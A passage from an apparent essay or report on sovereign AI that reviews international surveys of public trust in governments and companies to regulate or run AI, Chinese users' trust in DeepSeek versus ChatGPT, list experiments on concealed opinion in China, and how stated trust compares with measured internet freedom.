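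No government was involved, and the owner, the company and many of the users were American. Willison caught the problem because Grok displayed its searches. If xAI had instead tuned the model to share Musk's opinions, users would have seen no such search, and researchers would have had to compare thousands of answers to find the bias.

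## Surveys of whom people trust with AI

Politicians who promote sovereign AI often say that the public wants it. Pollsters have tested this by measuring institutional trust, meaning people's stated confidence in governments, companies and other institutions. Most people trust domestic controllers of AI more than foreign ones, with some large exceptions. People can also trust a controller that treats them badly.

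### Trust in governments to regulate AI

The broadest comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation. In early 2025 it asked about 32,000 adults in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that the median share with at least some trust was 55 per cent for people's own country, 53 per cent for the EU, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Each median is the figure for the country in the middle of the ranking, so countries count equally whatever their population. Trust in one's own country ranged from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece.

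People trusted their own country most in 13 of the 25 countries. Their own country tied for first in France, Hungary and the Netherlands. In the other nine, people trusted the EU or a foreign power more.

| Country | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Argentina | 33% | 31% | 35% | 39% |
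| Spain | 55% | 61% | 34% | 31% |
| Italy | 37% | 42% | 32% | 33% |
| South Korea | 55% | 53% | 58% | 21% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |

The gaps in South Korea, Japan and Germany are too small to mean much, since Pew interviewed only about a thousand people in most countries. The EU isn't really foreign to Spaniards, Italians or Germans, because they elect members of its parliament and their governments help write its laws. Nigeria and Greece are the clearest exceptions.

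Nigerians trusted the United States and China equally to regulate AI, and rated both 33 points above Nigeria. The two countries regulate AI very differently, so Nigerians were probably expressing a general opinion of each country rather than judging its rules. Poushter and colleagues found almost everywhere that people who liked a country were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, for example, 57 per cent of people who liked the United States trusted it to do so, compared with 12 per cent of those who disliked it.

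Pew found that Greeks trusted even China with AI more than they trusted Greece. Pew didn't ask why, but Greeks had recent reasons to doubt their government. In 2022 they learned that the Greek intelligence service had tapped an opposition leader's phone. Trust in the national government fell from 32 per cent in 2023 to 24 per cent in 2025, according to ot.gr (2026).

In Pew's survey, Americans were almost as willing to trust the EU (43 per cent) as their own country (44 per cent), and fewer of them distrusted the EU. According to dev.ua, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reports that only 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country covered. Wording and timing affect these numbers a good deal, as the 13-point difference from Pew's figure shows. Pew finished its interviews more than a year before the US government cut off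 foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, so foreigners may trust American regulation less now.

### Trust in companies at home and abroad

Edelman (2026), a public relations firm that advises companies on how to win trust, surveyed nearly 34,000 people in 28 countries in late 2025. It published how many people in eight of those countries trusted global companies based in their own country "to do what is right", and how many trusted companies based abroad.

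| Country | Trust in home companies | Trust in foreign companies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 75% | 44% | 31 |
| Germany | 63% | 34% | 29 |
| Japan | 58% | 29% | 29 |
| UK | 68% | 43% | 25 |
| China | 90% | 73% | 17 |
| United States | 60% | 44% | 16 |
| Mexico | 66% | 55% | 11 |
| Brazil | 60% | 53% | 7 |

People in all eight countries trusted domestic companies more than foreign ones, which supports the claim that people prefer domestic control. But Edelman asked about companies in general, not AI companies, and each foreign figure is an average of trust in companies from 14 other countries. A Canadian who trusts Japanese firms but distrusts Chinese ones would have mixed feelings about foreign AI, and the average would hide this.

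The gaps within each country are also more informative than the levels of trust. Chinese respondents reported more trust in foreign companies than Americans reported in American ones. Chinese people may have more faith in business, but people in different countries also use rating scales differently, and some feel less free to complain.

The preference for home companies has limits. Only 34 per cent of people across the 28 countries would support having fewer foreign companies if it meant higher prices. Nearly half said a company from a country they distrusted could win them over by hiring local people, and a similar share said it could do so by investing in long-term community projects. Edelman sells advice on how companies can win trust, so it has an interest in this finding, but the answers are plausible.

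People are warier of AI companies than of companies in general. In a survey published in 2024, Edelman found that trust in AI companies had fallen over five years from 61 to 53 per cent globally, and from 50 to 35 per cent in the United States. When Pew surveyed Americans in August 2024, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. An article from Brookings, an American think tank, concludes that people support regulation but trust neither technology companies nor governments to carry it out alone. Most of the leading AI companies are American, but that clearly hasn't been enough to reassure Americans.

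People can also admire a country's AI without trusting it. Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries other than China. People in 11 of those countries saw China as the leader in AI, according to flanders-china.be's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. In Canada, Britain and France, at least 40 per cent thought it was ahead of the United States. Yet The Next Web described a wide gap between this admiration and people's willingness to give China their data. More than three-quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country.

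Governments can fairly cite that last result as public support for sovereign AI, but it doesn't show that local storage would give people the protection they want. The CLOUD Act still applies to data that American companies store abroad, and keeping data in a domestic data centre doesn't stop citizens' own police from requesting it.

### Trust in the government's own use of AI

Governments both regulate AI and use it on citizens. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked about both general trust and AI in its latest survey. It surveyed people in 33 member countries, mostly in late 2025. *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43 per cent had little or none. A majority trusted their national government in only eight countries.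 People had more trust in the police and the courts.

The United States didn't take part, but the Partnership for Public Service, an American non-profit, asked Americans the same question in spring 2026. Only 27 per cent trusted the federal government, according to its *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*.

For the AI questions, the OECD listed six good outcomes and asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve each one.

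| Outcome of government AI | Share who were confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individuals | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about where and how agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People were more confident that government AI would be useful than that it would be fair, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). About 35 per cent weren't confident of any of the six things they were asked about. Greater doubt about fairness seems reasonable after Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair.

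Individuals who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI, but people in high-trust countries were not more optimistic overall. In Norway and Iceland, for example, most people trusted the national government, yet more than 40 per cent had no confidence in any of the six outcomes. A government that most people trust therefore can't assume that they also trust its use of AI. Many people may not have an opinion yet, since about a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know on some questions.

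### Chinese users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT

Surveys of trust in countries and companies can't show how people feel about particular AI systems. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China about DeepSeek and ChatGPT. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements about each chatbot. Some statements covered competence, such as whether the chatbot was accurate and reliable, and others covered emotional trust, such as whether the person would tell it about their feelings. The survey also asked about trust in institutions, including whether people agreed that the policies of the Party and government genuinely care about ordinary citizens.

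DeepSeek scored higher on average for both kinds of trust. Its lead depended heavily on how much people trusted Chinese institutions.

| Trust in institutions | Kind of trust in the chatbot | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Competence | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| High | Competence | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Low | Emotional | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| High | Emotional | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

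People with low trust in institutions rated the two chatbots almost equally, while those with high trust clearly preferred the Chinese one. Low trust here means one standard deviation below the average, or about 2.9 on a scale where 3 is neutral, so the study provides little evidence about committed critics of the government.

The sample was also unusual. Judging from the reported averages, about two-thirds of the participants were students, whose mean age was 19. All participants had to have used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product in the previous three months. Since China blocks ChatGPT, this requirement selected people willing to get around the block, who were probably more open to foreign technology than most Chinese people. DeepSeek's lead might be larger among the general public. On the other hand, the researchers collected the answers between February and April 2025, just after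 DeepSeek became famous around the world and a source of national pride.

Huang and colleagues suggest that people who trust the state see a Chinese chatbot's limits as protection. That may be true, but they didn't ask about censorship. Many users may not have noticed that DeepSeek refuses to discuss sensitive political topics. Someone who uses a chatbot for homework can reasonably call it reliable without ever seeing such a refusal.

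### Loyalty and limited information

A controller is trustworthy if it will treat people well, while trust is only the belief that it will. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, point out that people who trust AI too little miss out on useful help, while those who trust it too much may accept false answers or give away private information. They also warn that a chatbot can win undeserved trust with shallow explanations or irrelevant citations.

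People can trust their government out of national loyalty, whether or not it has earned that trust. Li (2025), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between. Both groups could be right, since a state may well treat its own citizens better than foreigners. But loyalty would produce the same answers, so we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. Li also found that people who thought AI was good for society and favoured international cooperation were more trusting of nearly everyone, including the rival. Their trust seems to reflect their own outlook as much as any government's behaviour.

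Party loyalty also affects trust. In March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes this gap as a change from earlier surveys. The regulator was American throughout, but the party in charge had changed. In most of the other countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were also more trusting.

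Many people also have very little information about AI. In India, 89 per cent trusted their country to regulate AI, but only 46 per cent said they had heard or read even a little about it. So at least 43 per cent expressed this trust without saying they had heard or read even a little about AI. They may have had good reasons to trust their government in general, but few could have been judging its record on AI.

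Better-informed people face a similar difficulty. Hardly anyone can inspect a model's training or find out whether an industry has captured its regulator. Many of the governments that bought from Crypto AG trusted it for decades, even though they had their own experts.

### List experiments and the fear of answering honestly

Some people may say they trust their government because they are afraid to say otherwise. When pollsters ask Chinese citizens directly, more than 90 per cent usually say they support the government. Researchers have used list experiments to find out how much of this support is sincere.

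Suppose a researcher randomly divides 1,000 people into two equal groups. She shows one group three harmless statements, such as "I exercise every week", and asks how many they agree with, but not which ones. She shows the other group the same three statements plus "I support the government". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, the extra 0.6 comes from the added statement, so about 60 per cent of people support the government. A person who answers "two" hasn't revealed their opinion of the government, because they could agree with any two of the statements.

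This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so real support could be anywhere from 48 to 72 per cent. Asking all 1,000 people directly would reduce the margin to about 3 points, but some might be afraid to answer honestly.

The protection isn't perfect either. Someone who agrees with none of the four statements has to answer "zero", which reveals that they don't support the government. If they are frightened, they may say "one" instead, which makes the estimate of support too high. Careless people who pick a number at random also distort the result. They will average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, as if half of them supported the government. If a quarter of the sample did this and 90 per cent of the rest sincerely supported the government,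 the estimate of support would be 80 per cent.

In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick found that over 90 per cent of respondents supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but between 50 and 70 per cent did in list experiments, which hide individual answers. They consider 50 to 70 per cent a maximum, because some respondents may not have trusted the method to protect them. Careless answers could explain part of the drop, but to explain all of a fall from 90 to 65 per cent, more than 60 per cent of the sample would have to have answered carelessly.

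Other teams have found similar levels of support. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects results including 62 per cent trust in national leaders and 66 per cent confidence in the national government. An early experiment found a gap of only 4 points between the list and the direct question. Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* (2022) confirmed that a majority trusts the central government even after allowing for exaggeration, but described that government as "both more trusted and feared" than local government. It found no evidence that a majority supported removing the limit on presidential terms.

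Some evidence suggests that fear matters less than these gaps imply. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese people gave no more politically correct answers when told that the Communist Party was involved in the survey. *In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, used a timed test of automatic associations, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire. It found that the Chinese public does trust the government intuitively, although this trust was unrelated to the trust that individuals stated openly. Fear also varies between authoritarian states, or at least between periods. When Timothy Frye and colleagues (2017) used lists in Russia in 2015, support for Vladimir Putin was around 80 per cent, only a few points lower than in direct questions.

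Most likely, a majority of Chinese people do support their government, but a much smaller majority than the usual surveys suggest. This affects the results on AI. Li found that Chinese people trusted their own government most, but some may have thought it unwise to say anything else. In the study of chatbot users, a cautious person might have praised both the Party and DeepSeek while being frank about ChatGPT. That alone could produce some of the link between trust in institutions and a preference for the Chinese model.

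Sincere trust in a government doesn't prove that it treats its citizens well. The Chinese government controls much of what people in China can read about it, so a person in Chengdu can trust it without having heard about the people it has jailed for their posts.

### Trust beside the measured quality of government

To find out whether trust is deserved, researchers need a separate measure of how institutions behave. The OECD likewise describes its survey as a complement to indicators of how government systems work in practice.

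In *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022), the political scientist Pippa Norris compared survey answers about trust from around a hundred societies with independent measures of the quality of their governments. Norris calls trust in a bad government credulous and distrust of a good one cynical, and regards both as errors. Trust followed the quality of government more closely in open societies, where people can read critical news and argue about it, than in closed ones. This makes sense, because people can't adjust their trust to failures they never hear about. High trust is therefore weaker evidence of good government in closed societies, where citizens most need to be warned about a bad one.

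Ratings of internet freedom allow a comparison that is rougher but closer to AI. Freedom House scores countries from 0 to 100 each year for its report *Freedom on the Net*. It gives up to 25 points for internet access, 35 for the absence of limits on content, and 40 for respect for users' rights, including freedom from surveillance and from prison for what they post. It rates a country free at 70 or above and not free below 40.

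| Country | Trust in own country to regulate AI (Pew, 2025) | Internet freedom (Freedom House, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | Partly free |
| Indonesia | 74% | Partly free |
| Germany | 70% | Free |
| Canada | 64% | Free |
| Turkey | 60% | Not free |
| United States | 44% | Free |
| Japan | 41% | Free |
| Italy | 37% | Free |

Pew found that Turks are much more likely than Italians to trust their own country to regulate AI, although Turkey blocks websites and prosecutes people for their posts far more often than Italy does. The contrast between trust and freedom is even sharper in China, which Pew didn't survey. Freedom House gives China 9 points out of 100, tied with Myanmar for the lowest score in its table. In Edelman's survey, China and the United Arab Emirates, which Freedom House also rates as not free, had the highest average trust in business, government, media and non-profits,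 at 80 per cent. Japan had the lowest, at 38 per cent.

Eight countries are too few to establish a general pattern, and Germany and Canada combine high trust with a free internet. Internet freedom is only one part of how a government treats people. A Turk may trust the state because its online services work well, and an Indian may value cheap digital payments more than the right to criticise a minister. Freedom House relies on the judgement of its staff and outside experts, and the US government has long provided much of its funding. Still, website bans and prison sentences are on the public record, and Turkey's low rating would be hard to attribute to American bias alone.

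A free press may reduce trust, because it exposes scandals such as Robodebt that the government of a closed country could hide. Low trust in an open country is therefore partly a sign that people can find out what their government does.

Surveys are still the best way to learn what citizens want and whom they would accept, and a democratic government has good reason to care about both. If Canadian patients don't trust a foreign company, some may avoid its online clinic, even if the clinic is excellent. A health ministry could reasonably choose a Canadian supplier for that reason. But to find out whether the Canadian company would keep patients' records safer, the ministry would have to examine its security, contracts and history of leaks.
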